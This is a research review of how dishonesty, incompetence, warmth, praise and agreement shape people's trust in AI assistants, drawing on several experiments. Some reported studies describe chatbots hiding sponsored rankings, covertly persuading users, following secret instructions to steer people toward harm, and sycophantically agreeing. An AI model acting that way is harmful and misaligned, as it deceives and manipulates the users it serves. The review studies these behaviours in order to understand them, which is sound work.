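McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) set out to validate a trust questionnaire in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, but their results also let us compare dishonesty with incompetence. In each of two studies, 270 Americans read a short scenario about one of three AI applications. About 90 of them read about an assistant on a website that compares phone plans. These participants imagined that they wanted a long-term plan and had used the assistant once before, for a six-month plan.

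The first study varied how well the assistant had performed. Half the participants read that its top-listed plan had poor reception and too little data, and that they had been stuck with it for six months. The other half read that they had been happy with the plan. The second study varied the assistant's integrity. Half read that the assistant had listed plans from paying companies first without telling them, that the best plans were on the second page, and that they had ended up paying more than they needed to. The other half read that sponsorship had not affected the list and that the best plan was at the top.

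Participants then completed the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and rated three statements about whether they would follow the assistant's recommendation. Both sets of ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| What varied | Trust after bad experience | Trust after good experience | Difference in trust (d) | Intention after bad experience | Intention after good experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 3.38 | 5.03 | 1.9 | 2.82 | 5.04 |
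| Hidden sponsorship | 2.83 | 5.09 | 2.48 | 2.92 | 5.22 |

Hidden sponsorship discouraged people from taking the assistant's advice about as much as poor performance did. This seems to be evidence against the premise that reliance follows perceived competence, because people who cared only about competence should have ignored the sponsorship.

But the sponsored assistant had also given bad advice that cost the customer money, and participants may have rated it lower for that without caring much why it gave the advice. A better test would vary hidden sponsorship and bad advice separately, so that some participants read about an assistant that concealed its sponsors but still recommended the best plan. In addition, the other scenario assured participants that sponsorship had played no part. Real assistants seldom come with that assurance, so the gap between the scenarios probably overstates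 how far hidden sponsorship would lower trust in an ordinary assistant.

The figures don't show that dishonesty harms trust more than incompetence does. With about 45 people in each group, values of d this large have margins of error of roughly 0.5, and the two values come from separate samples. When McGrath and colleagues reused the phone-plan scenarios nine months later, the same questionnaire gave a d of 1.6 for performance and 1.8 for sponsorship.

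Participants also reported only what they intended to do. They had no list of plans in front of them and lost nothing by saying that they would ignore the assistant. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. Someone who says that they would never again listen to a sponsored assistant might still listen to it when they need a phone plan soon.

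Trust scores predicted intentions so well that knowing which phone-plan scenario a person had read added almost nothing to the prediction. This does not establish that both failings reduce reliance by reducing trust. The trust scale includes "I can trust the system", and the intention scale includes "I would follow the system's recommendation." These are close to being the same question, so the two scores would rise and fall together whatever caused what.

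### What a shorter questionnaire hides

Twelve questions are too many to ask repeatedly during a task, so McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version of the scale. They chose the items partly by how closely each correlated with the total score and with people's intentions. The three items cover how confident people are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and whether they can trust it. The short version omits the full scale's items on whether the system has integrity, is deceptive or behaves in an underhanded manner.

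McGrath and colleagues took this as a sign that performance comes first when people judge AI, but it may instead reflect how general the items are. The most general items tend to predict a total score best, and "I can trust the AI assistant" covers both honesty and ability. An item about a single trait will usually predict the total less well, however much that trait matters.

In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, scores on the short scale were lower after either failing. They averaged 2.66 after poor performance and 5.22 after good performance, and 2.92 after hidden sponsorship and 5.30 after honest ranking. McGrath and colleagues count this in the scale's favour, since it detects a breach of integrity without asking about integrity. However, the scores alone don't show which failing people had read about.

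This is as serious a problem for research on flattery as using a warmth score that mixes friendliness with honesty. If compliments made an assistant seem less honest but no less able, its score on the short scale might fall slightly, and a researcher could easily conclude that compliments make assistants seem less competent.

### One lie and one mistake

A single dishonest act is usually stronger evidence about someone's character than a single honest one. In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer attributed this to our expectation that honest people will hardly ever cheat, while dishonest people will behave honestly much of the time, if only because they often have nothing to gain by cheating. The reverse is true of ability. A skilled chess player sometimes plays badly, but a beginner can't play brilliantly, so one brilliant game is stronger evidence about a player's skill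 than one poor game.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large the difference can be:

$$\frac{P(\text{dishonest}\mid\text{act})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{act})}=\frac{P(\text{dishonest})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{act}\mid\text{dishonest})}{P(\text{act}\mid\text{honest})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all advisers are dishonest, and that a dishonest adviser cheats a given client 30 per cent of the time and an honest one 1 per cent of the time. If a client catches an adviser cheating, the probability that the adviser is dishonest rises from 50 to 97 per cent. If the adviser treats the client honestly, it falls only to 41 per cent. The pattern reverses for skill. If experts solve a certain hard problem 30 per cent of the time and novices 1 per cent, one success raises the probability that someone is an expert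 from 50 to 97 per cent, and one failure lowers it only to 41 per cent.

A bad phone plan harmed trust about as much as a hidden sponsor did, though on this account it should have done much less harm. One reason may be that comparing phone plans seems easy, and a skilled adviser seldom fails at an easy task. Everett and colleagues note that trust in algorithms drops quickly after errors, especially on tasks that people consider easy. People may also expect software to behave the same way every time, and so treat one failure as a sign of many more.

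An empty compliment is much weaker evidence of dishonesty than a hidden sponsor, because honest people give empty compliments too. If 60 per cent of honest advisers and 90 per cent of dishonest ones would praise a client whose work they had never seen, the praise multiplies the odds of dishonesty by only 1.5, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 60 per cent. A few compliments should therefore reduce perceived integrity only slightly, if at all.

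How people can win back trust also depends on whether their honesty or their ability is in doubt. In experiments that Peter Kim and colleagues published in 2004, participants watched a job interview with an accountant whom a previous employer had linked to an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accountant was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was of breaking them on purpose. Admitting a mistake does little damage because able people also make mistakes and can learn from them, whereas admitting a lie confirms something that honest people hardly ever do. Kim and colleagues also found that denial backfired when evidence of guilt later came out.

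Assistants apologise readily, and *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews how well this works, with mixed results. In one earlier study it cites, an apology restored an artificial agent's likeability but did much less for its perceived intelligence. The review also lists following through on promises as a component of an effective apology. An assistant that apologised for its hidden sponsors could not follow through by itself, because only the company could stop selling the sponsored places.

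### Sponsored answers in practice

McGrath and colleagues' participants read about sponsored recommendations in 2023. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. It also describes an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently steered them towards it.

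Companies can attach an advertisement to a chatbot's answer without changing the answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses this arrangement to compare where the advertisement should go and whether it should carry a label. An advertisement beside an honest answer may be annoying, but one that shapes the answer calls the assistant's honesty into question. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) surveyed 48 people, whose most common worry about advertisements in chatbot answers was trust and objectivity.

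To see what people actually do, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book that they expected to receive. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. They scored each person on the share of the named books that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who had noticed no favouring.

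| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

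The strongest predictors of a successful conversation were caveats about the books that weren't sponsored and flat descriptions of them, followed by tailoring the description of a sponsored book to the reader. Praise could not explain why some conversations worked better than others, because the persuading chatbots praised almost every sponsored book. Watching for flattery would therefore not have helped customers recognise the conversations most likely to persuade them.

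Perceived integrity was not a main outcome. It probably fell little in most cases, since only 22 per cent of people who talked to the openly persuading chatbot reported any bias. Their choices therefore show how effective hidden sponsorship can be, but not whether people rely on an assistant they consider dishonest.

The labelled version comes closer, because those participants knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books, and more than half still chose one. The fall from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant, but the margin of error allows for a drop of about 12 points, so the labels may have had a worthwhile effect. It is also unclear how the labels affected perceived integrity. An assistant that discloses its sponsors is biased but not deceptive, and some people may have viewed it more favourably because of the disclosure.

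Salvi and colleagues also measured how people reacted to full disclosure, using a design that avoids the problem with the phone-plan scenario. Participants chose whether to keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, once before learning which books were sponsored and again afterwards. Only their knowledge of how the system had promoted the book changed between the two choices. Among those who had talked to a persuading chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third. It hardly changed among those who had used the search page. Learning about the persuasion made some people value their choice less, but most stuck with what they had chosen. This is weaker evidence about the assistant's future influence, because nobody had to decide whether to take its advice again.

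Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) did measure perceived integrity in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, although the hidden aims in their experiment went beyond advertising. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money, while the chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful. About half the participants saw labels that named the chatbot's manipulative tactics and explained its hidden aims. The labels lowered ratings of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations and of its good intentions by 0.84. Ratings of its capability fell by 0.52, and so did people's intention to act on its advice. The beliefs of participants who saw labels moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who saw none.

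This is a milder version of the predicted pattern. Perceived integrity fell the most, but perceived competence and the intention to follow the advice also fell, both by the same amount. The labels also explained how the hidden aims could harm people, which is a good reason to ignore the advice whatever one thinks of the chatbot's character.

One rating didn't fit the division between integrity and competence. Hidden sponsorship lowered ratings of "reliable" by 0.78, almost as much as "ethical", although reliability is a performance item in the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, the questionnaire that Smith and colleagues took it from. Hidden sponsorship also lowered scores on McGrath and colleagues' short scale, which has only three items, including "reliable". People may call an assistant unreliable because it makes mistakes or because they suspect its motives.

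Smith and colleagues also read the 1,927 messages that participants in the labelled group sent. About 28 per cent disputed the content of the chatbot's advice, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged its motives. Another 40 per cent showed no resistance.

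## Warmth and competence varied in a chatbot's replies

A hidden sponsor gives people a concrete reason to doubt an assistant's honesty, but usually they can judge only by its manner and the quality of its answers. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's warmth and competence while people talked to it, and found that competence affected trust far more than warmth did. Other researchers have found the reverse, partly because they defined warmth differently.

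### Three levels of each trait

Kadambi and colleagues recruited 133 people from the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles area. They excluded 18, mostly for technical problems, and analysed the results of the other 115, whose average age was about 21. Each person discussed one topic with the chatbot: biology, nineteenth-century American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationship advice. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 2.0, and everyone knew it was an AI.

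For 58 of the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. Each of these participants had two exchanges with every combination and then rated it on seven-point scales. A single question measured trust, "To what extent do you trust this AI?" The table gives the average change in each rating, in points, as one trait rose from its minimal level.

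| Rating | Competence: medium | Competence: maximal | Warmth: medium | Warmth: maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +1.97 | +2.31 | +0.54 | +0.60 |
| Usefulness | +2.56 | +3.02 | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Frustration | −1.95 | −2.16 | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| Seeming human | not significant | not significant | +1.02 | +1.31 |
| Perceived competence | +2.47 | +2.97 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Perceived warmth | +1.12 | +0.86 | +1.75 | +2.83 |

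Competence raised trust about four times as much as warmth did, but it did not significantly change how human the chatbot seemed. Warmth made the chatbot seem much more human.

Kadambi and colleagues report the effect of competence on trust as a d of 0.62 at the medium level and 0.72 at the maximal level. These values aren't on the same scale as the d of 1.9 for a bad phone plan, because they equal the t statistic divided by the square root of its degrees of freedom, which in this design is much smaller than the usual d. The published standard errors imply that one person's trust ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Dividing the effects in points by that figure gives values of roughly 1.5 and 1.7.

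Part of this large effect probably comes from the quality of the answers. A cold chatbot can give the same answer as a friendly one, only more curtly, but a chatbot told to be incompetent is likely to give worse answers. People who trusted it less may simply have noticed that its answers about biology were poor.

The effect of warmth on trust levelled off after the medium step. Participants noticed the increase from medium to maximal, and their ratings of warmth rose by another 1.08 points, but trust rose by only 0.06 (margin of error about ±0.3). Perceived competence hardly changed either. This is some evidence for the premise that an eager manner doesn't affect perceived competence, although the instructions didn't specifically ask for praise.

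In Kadambi and colleagues' tests, warmth reduced frustration on average, and its effect on how human the chatbot seemed did not depend significantly on competence (p = 0.15). These results give little support to their suggestion that a very friendly but incompetent chatbot seemed less human and more frustrating, and that people might see such a chatbot as sycophantic.

The other 57 participants went through the same procedure with chatbot replies that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone else thinks or feels, and affective empathy means sharing the feeling. Both made the chatbot seem more human, but only cognitive empathy raised trust, by about half a point.

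That half point may be another effect of competence. At the medium level, the instruction to show cognitive empathy raised perceived competence by 0.74 points, but it raised ratings of how well the chatbot understood the user's perspective by only 0.25, which was not significant. Participants seem to have found the chatbot more capable rather than more understanding.

### Eight fundraisers called Alex

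Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, also asked people to make a decision. In their study, 360 people in Britain and the European Union talked for three minutes to a chatbot called Alex, which was raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Each participant talked to one of eight versions of Alex, which was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The pessimistic versions dwelt on loss and death and never mentioned hope. The submissive ones were apologetic and hesitant. The rational ones cited statistics, and the emotional ones told personal stories.

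Rational reasoning raised perceived competence by 0.36 points. Pessimism lowered perceived competence by 0.37 points and trust by 0.22. Submissiveness, the closest of these styles to ingratiation, raised perceived benevolence by 0.21 points, but this effect was borderline significant. Submissiveness had no significant effect on trust or perceived competence.

The test of submissiveness was weak, however. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59 per cent correctly identified whether Alex was authoritative or submissive. When Alex was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter recognised the submissiveness, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident even when the speaker keeps apologising.

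After the conversation, participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to give to the charity. The amounts did not differ significantly across the eight versions (p = 0.07). Participants gave slightly more after talking to the pessimistic versions than to the optimistic ones, but this difference was also borderline and accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation.

Yet people who trusted Alex more did give more. Each extra point of trust went with another €0.97, and each extra point of perceived competence with another €0.92. If changing Alex's manner had worked in the same way, pessimism should have reduced the average gift by about 55 cents:

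$$0.22 \times 0.97 + 0.37 \times 0.92 \approx 0.55$$

The order of the questions may explain why it didn't. Participants rated Alex after deciding what to give, so generous donors may have rated it favourably to match their donation. Genç and colleagues suspect that pessimism makes people feel bad and so more willing to give, but participants who felt worse tended to give less.

Donations did not fall when Alex's manner made the chatbot seem less competent, which weakens the premise that reliance depends on perceived competence. But donating is only loosely a form of reliance, because a donor can doubt Alex and still care about displaced animals, and it is easy to be generous with virtual money.

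### Choosing a system that is on your side

Gilad, Amir and Levontin (2021), in *The effects of warmth and competence perceptions on users' choice*, asked participants to choose between a high-warmth system and a high-competence one. More of them preferred the warm system, even when it was plainly less competent.

*Winning Warmth in AI Systems*, an article from the researchers' university, Technion, describes one of these choices, between two systems that recommend car insurance. The first used an algorithm trained on data from 1,000 insurance plans and was developed to help people like the participants. The second used a state-of-the-art neural network trained on data from a million plans, but was developed to help insurance agents make better offers. Most participants chose the first.

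These were "faceless" systems, like search engines and navigation apps, so participants weren't responding to a friendly tone. Gilad and colleagues defined warmth as whom the system mainly benefits, which is close to what the management model calls benevolence. By that definition, the participants chose sensibly, because a system that serves the insurance agents could use its extra skill against the customer, and data on 1,000 plans may be enough to find a good one.

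This definition has a basis in the warmth-competence model, in which people judge warmth partly by whether another person's interests fit with their own. In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) ran nine studies with 3,300 participants and found that people also saw AI systems as warmer when the systems' interests aligned with human interests. People saw the systems as more competent when they operated without human direction.

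McKee and colleagues also asked 99 people to describe well-known systems, such as Siri and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, in their own words. About 10.7 per cent of what they wrote concerned competence and 9.4 per cent concerned warmth. People wrote more about competence when describing game-playing systems and more about warmth when describing recommendation systems.

In the last of the nine studies, participants played a prisoner's dilemma with an AI. In this game each player gains by betraying the other, but if both betray, they do worse than if both cooperate. Participants' judgements of the AI's warmth and of its competence both predicted whether they cooperated.

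### A toddler and a trained professional

An experiment from before the current generation of assistants changed only what people expected. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, told participants that a travel-booking chatbot was modelled on a particular kind of person. A "trained professional travel assistant" suggested both warmth and competence, a "toddler" only warmth, a "shrewd travel executive" only competence, and an "inexperienced teenager" neither.

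The chatbot was really one of five customer-support workers, who typed emotionally neutral replies and did not know which description the participant had read. Any difference in how people judged the chatbot therefore came from the description.

In a study of 80 people who read a description of the chatbot but never used it, people were more willing to try it when the description presented it as highly competent. Their willingness averaged 2.95 on a five-point scale for those descriptions and 1.5 for the others. Warmth had a smaller effect, with averages of 2.48 for warm descriptions and 1.96 for the others.

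The effect of competence reversed for people who had used the chatbot. In the main study of 140 participants, willingness to keep using it averaged 3.42 after a high-competence description and 4.25 after a low-competence one. People also found the chatbot easier to use if they had expected less of it.

Khadpe and colleagues compared two theories of expectations. Assimilation theory holds that people see what they expect to see, so a flattering description should improve their opinion of the chatbot. Contrast theory holds that people judge the gap between what they expected and what they got, so the same description should lower their opinion. The competence results fit contrast theory.

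A follow-up with about 20 people per description suggests that only extremely low expectations of a chatbot make people much more willing to keep using it. Willingness averaged 4.42 when the chatbot was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional, but ratings for the descriptions in between, such as "middle schooler" and "recent graduate", did not differ significantly from one another.

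The results for warmth partly fit assimilation theory. People given a warm description of the chatbot were more willing to cooperate with it, and their conversations averaged 101 words instead of 82. But they were no more willing to keep using it.

The competence result may not fully apply to current assistants. In 2020, people were pleasantly surprised when a chatbot performed as well as a human travel agent, especially if it had been described as a "toddler". People who use an assistant every day can judge it from their own experience, so a description probably matters less to them.

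### Why the results disagree

Gilad and colleagues' participants chose between two insurance systems they could not test, so they had to rely on what they read about each system's purpose and training. Kadambi and colleagues' participants had seen the chatbot's answers and could judge its competence directly. But even after learners had used an AI tutor, its perceived warmth, like its perceived competence, strongly predicted whether they were willing to use it again, according to *LearnLM* (2024), a report on adapting Gemini for education.

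The stage of use can't fully explain this. Khadpe and colleagues' 80 readers had not used the chatbot either, yet competence affected them almost three times as much as warmth did.

A researcher could also make either trait look more important by choosing more extreme versions of it. A toddler and a trained professional, for example, differ greatly in competence, but both are fairly warm. The two insurance systems may both be competent enough to be useful, while differing greatly in whose interests they serve.

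Kadambi and colleagues' figures allow a rough correction for this, because participants rated how warm and how competent each version seemed. Let c be the trust gained for each extra point of perceived competence and w the trust gained for each extra point of perceived warmth. If the instructions affected trust only through these two perceptions, the changes from minimal to medium give one equation for the competence instructions and one for the warmth instructions:

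$$2.47c + 1.12w = 1.97$$

$$0.44c + 1.75w = 0.54$$

The solution is c ≈ 0.74 and w ≈ 0.12, and the changes from minimal to maximal give almost the same values. A point of competence therefore added about six times as much trust as a point of warmth, so a difference in range does not explain why competence mattered more in this experiment. The calculation also suggests that much of warmth's small effect on trust arose because a warmer chatbot seemed more competent.

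The different meanings of warmth probably explain more. Suppose a catering company built an assistant to sell as many lunches as possible. The organiser of the village fair would have good reason to avoid it, even if it was clever and friendly. She would have much less reason to avoid an independent assistant that was merely curt. Gilad and colleagues tested something like the first case, while Kadambi and colleagues tested something closer to the second.

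The kind of chatbot and the stakes may matter too. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, including Huang and Ki's study of healthcare chatbots. Huang and Ki found that warmth built more trust than competence when the chatbot was human-like, and that the reverse was true when it was machine-like.

In the experiment that PsyPost describes, 447 people in China talked to a warm or a businesslike chatbot before it gave its view of a moral dilemma. They tended to trust the warm one more when nobody's life was at risk. In life-or-death dilemmas, they saw the businesslike one as the better moral agent.

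Kadambi and colleagues found no difference in trust between personal and factual topics. But only 12 to 16 people discussed each topic with the chatbot that varied in warmth and competence, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

### Honesty inside the warmth instruction

Kadambi and colleagues' instructions to the chatbot associated warmth with "friendliness, trustworthiness, kindness, and sincerity", but the question that participants then answered about warmth gave only "friendly" as an example. The ratings therefore can't show whether a chatbot aiming for maximal warmth became more candid, more effusive or both.

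This leaves two explanations for why trust levelled off. Perhaps people want a chatbot to be reasonably pleasant and don't care about friendliness beyond that. Or perhaps the extra friendliness did increase trust but also made the chatbot seem insincere, and the two effects cancelled out. The second explanation would follow from the ingratiation hypothesis, but testing it requires a separate question about honesty, which Kadambi and colleagues did not ask.

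The other experiments have the same gap. Genç and colleagues' questionnaire covered benevolence, competence, risk and general trust, but not integrity. Khadpe and colleagues measured warmth by asking whether the chatbot was warm and good-natured, which does not measure integrity because a flatterer can be both. McKee and colleagues counted words about morality separately from words about sociability, but they studied people's impressions of existing systems and did not vary how friendly those systems were.

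Few of these researchers measured reliance either, a common omission in work on trust in AI. Of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, 24 measured trust only by asking people about it. Kadambi and colleagues' participants never had to act on what the chatbot told them.

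## Praise and agreement varied separately

Flattering assistants tend to both praise and agree, so it is hard to tell which makes people doubt them. But an assistant could compliment the organiser of the village fair and still recommend 140 lunches instead of her 100, or agree with her figure without praising her. Sun and Wang built a chatbot for each combination of praise and agreement, and asked people how sincere each one seemed.

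### Four chatbots on driverless cars

Each of the 224 participants, all in the United States, discussed driverless cars with one of four chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sun and Wang chose the topic because opinion on it was evenly divided. In a pretest, 45 per cent of 101 people were in favour and 40 per cent against. Two of the chatbots started with a balanced view and then moved towards the participant's opinion, however uninformed it was. The other two kept giving pros and cons. In each pair, one chatbot was warm and enthusiastic and the other detached.

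In the published sample conversations, when a sceptic mentioned hacking and sensor failures, the praising, agreeing chatbot replied, "You're absolutely spot-on about cybersecurity," and later added that research "totally backs you up". The praising, balanced chatbot also called hacking "such a thoughtful point", but then described how much carmakers were investing in protection. The neutral, agreeing chatbot told an enthusiast, "Available data supports your observation," and listed more advantages. The neutral, balanced chatbot answered similar enthusiasm with a list of obstacles and concluded that the evidence justified "neither complete rejection nor unconditional acceptance".

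The neutral chatbots differed from the praising ones in more than praise. Sun and Wang instructed them to be machine-like, precise and authoritative, and never to apologise or hedge. An authoritative tone could make a chatbot seem more competent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compliments. Sun and Wang acknowledge that they may have confused neutrality with formality.

Participants also noticed less of a difference than the samples suggest. On a seven-point scale of how far the chatbot had shifted towards their views, they rated the agreeing chatbots 4.58 on average and the balanced ones 4.01. The published friendliness averages are almost the same for the warm and detached chatbots, but the significance test reported with them implies a gap of about half a point, so at least one of those figures is probably a misprint.

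### An interaction between praise and agreement

Sun and Wang measured perceived authenticity with three statements: that the chatbot's responses felt artificial, that its messages seemed insincere, and that it was "pretending something just to please its users". They reversed the scores, so a higher number on the seven-point scale means the chatbot seemed more authentic.

| Tone | Agreeing chatbot | Balanced chatbot |
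|---|---|---|
| Praising | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement was associated with lower authenticity when the chatbot praised people and with higher authenticity when it did not. Averaged over the conditions with and without praise, agreement made no significant difference (p = 0.81). The interaction between praise and agreement was significant (p = 0.033) but small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in authenticity that the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.02).

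Sun and Wang describe the gap between the two praising chatbots as significant, but their standard errors suggest it is not. That gap is 0.48 points, with a margin of error of about 0.56. The gap between the neutral chatbots is 0.38, with a margin of about 0.57. There is reasonable evidence that the effect of agreement depends on the chatbot's tone, but much weaker evidence that agreement does harm in one tone or good in the other. Even if the true interaction is as large as the one they found, a repeat of the experiment with the same number of people would find it significant only slightly more than half the time.

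The ingratiation hypothesis is about praise, so the more relevant comparison is between the two tones. Praise lowered the perceived authenticity of the agreeing chatbot by 0.54 points and raised that of the balanced one by 0.32. Neither change is quite significant, and their average is a drop of 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.4. On this evidence, compliments do not make an assistant seem much less sincere in general, but they may when the assistant also agrees with the user.

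### Authenticity as a stand-in for integrity

Two of the three authenticity statements come close to measuring perceived integrity, since an assistant that pretends in order to please people is not being honest. The third, "artificial", is less closely related, because an honest chatbot can sound artificial, and one that recites pros and cons in a machine-like tone almost certainly will. This may be why the neutral, balanced chatbot scored lower than the neutral, agreeing one, even though it had done nothing insincere. Praise could also make a chatbot seem both less artificial and more eager to please, and averaging the three statements would hide both effects.

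None of the statements is about whether the chatbot tells the truth or keeps to any principles. Mayer and colleagues counted consistency as evidence of integrity, yet the chatbot with the highest authenticity score had been instructed to abandon its opening position.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of a questionnaire on how sycophantic a chatbot seems. The first version included similar items, on sincerity and naturalness, but the researchers dropped them because the answers weren't consistently related to answers about the other signs of sycophancy. People may not think of sincerity as simply the opposite of sycophancy.

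The final questionnaire has three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. In two studies, 291 and 295 people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot. The table gives the correlations from both studies.

| How the chatbot seemed | Trust | Quality of information | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsequious | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 | −0.18, −0.23 |
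| Uncritically agreeable | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Excited | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.29, 0.32 |

Sun and Wang's praising chatbots were both flattering and enthusiastic. If flattery reduces trust and enthusiasm increases it, the two effects could largely cancel out, which would explain why praise had so little effect overall.

The near-zero correlations for agreement may also be misleading, because chatbots that seemed agreeable tended to seem obsequious too (r = 0.49 in the larger study). A partial correlation estimates how agreement relates to trust among chatbots that seemed equally obsequious:

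$$\frac{0.02-(-0.34)(0.49)}{\sqrt{(1-0.34^2)(1-0.49^2)}}\approx 0.23$$

The same calculation for the other study gives 0.19. People therefore placed somewhat more trust in an agreeable chatbot when it didn't also seem to flatter the user, much as Sun and Wang's participants found agreement more authentic when the tone was neutral.

People rated the quality of information lower when the chatbot seemed obsequious, which counts against the premise that praise doesn't affect perceived competence. But these results are correlations, and a halo effect could produce them. Rehani and colleagues' participants also observed the flattery rather than receiving it.

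### Whether trust itself fell

Sun and Wang conclude that a complimentary chatbot loses trust when it adapts to the user's opinion. Their measure of cognitive trust mixes integrity with competence, because it covered whether the chatbot seemed trustworthy, reliable, informed and expert. Their measure of affective trust covered emotional attachment, such as whether people would miss the chatbot if they could no longer use it. But they do not report the average trust in each of the four chatbots, or any direct test of whether it differed.

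Sun and Wang base their conclusion on indirect effects instead. An indirect effect is the change in an intermediate rating multiplied by the strength of the link between that rating and trust. The three intermediate ratings were authenticity, social presence (the sense of being in contact with someone) and psychological reactance (the irritation and resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them). Social presence averaged 4.10 for the praising chatbots and 3.56 for the neutral ones. Reactance averaged 2.09 for the agreeing chatbots and 2.75 for the balanced ones.

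The table shows the indirect effects in points, with 95 per cent intervals. The bottom row shows how much worse the indirect effect of praise through authenticity was when the chatbot agreed than when it stayed balanced.

| Route | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, through social presence | 0.16 (0.03 to 0.32) | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.50) | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.36) |
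| Agreement, through lower reactance | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.42) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.28) |
| Praise with agreement, through authenticity | −0.16 (−0.37 to −0.01) | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.05) | −0.12 (−0.24 to −0.05) |

Sun and Wang treat their hypothesis about reactance as confirmed for all three outcomes, but the interval for affective trust includes zero. Not being argued with may have made people find the chatbot more credible without making them like it more. In the bottom row, the interval for cognitive trust barely excludes zero, and the other two intervals are much narrower than they should be given their standard errors.

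A rough calculation shows why a negative route through authenticity doesn't mean that trust fell. The interaction changed authenticity by 0.86 points and cognitive trust by 0.16, so each point of authenticity was worth about 0.19 points of trust. Adding praise to an agreeing chatbot lowered authenticity by 0.54 points but also gained 0.16 points of trust through social presence:

$$0.16-0.54\times0.19\approx0.06$$

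Adding agreement to a praising chatbot lowered authenticity by 0.48 points but gained 0.25 points of trust through lower reactance:

$$0.25-0.48\times0.19\approx0.16$$

By these figures, people should have trusted the chatbot that both praised and agreed at least as much as one that did only one or the other. The calculation is crude because the three routes come from separate analyses, probably overlap, and may miss other ways that tone affects trust. The link between authenticity and trust is also only a correlation, and may be partly a halo effect.

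In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 Americans each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of a chatbot. Trust averaged 4.26 out of 5 for the ordinary version and 3.73 for a version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Two versions told to be more agreeable and validating were trusted no more than the ordinary one, perhaps because it was already agreeable. On a set of two-option questions, the ordinary version agreed with the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for the accuracy-first version.

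People trusted the least sycophantic chatbot least, the opposite of what the ingratiation hypothesis would lead us to expect for perceived integrity. But Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both the chatbot's tone and how much it agreed, and they acknowledge they can't tell which change lowered trust. Participants also found the accuracy-first version much less respectful, so it may have come across as combative.

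People seem to lose more trust in a chatbot when it contradicts them than when it merely doesn't agree with them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared three chatbots. Trust averaged 5.49 for a balanced one, 5.17 for one that reinforced people's views and 4.56 for one that opposed them. One participant called the opposing chatbot "rigid and pushy about its opinion". The study had only 83 participants, so the balanced chatbot's small advantage over the reinforcing one could easily be chance, but there is no sign that balance reduced trust.

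### Why people thought the chatbot agreed

Some of Sun and Wang's participants thought the chatbot agreed with them because their arguments were good. A 26-year-old man who had talked to the neutral, agreeing chatbot noticed that it kept agreeing, but didn't think this was because of its programming. "I think I was making good points," he wrote. Another man, aged 22, thought it "totally fine for an AI to adjust" to a user whose arguments were valid. These participants didn't see agreement as a sign of dishonesty, since an honest adviser also changes its mind when it hears a good argument.

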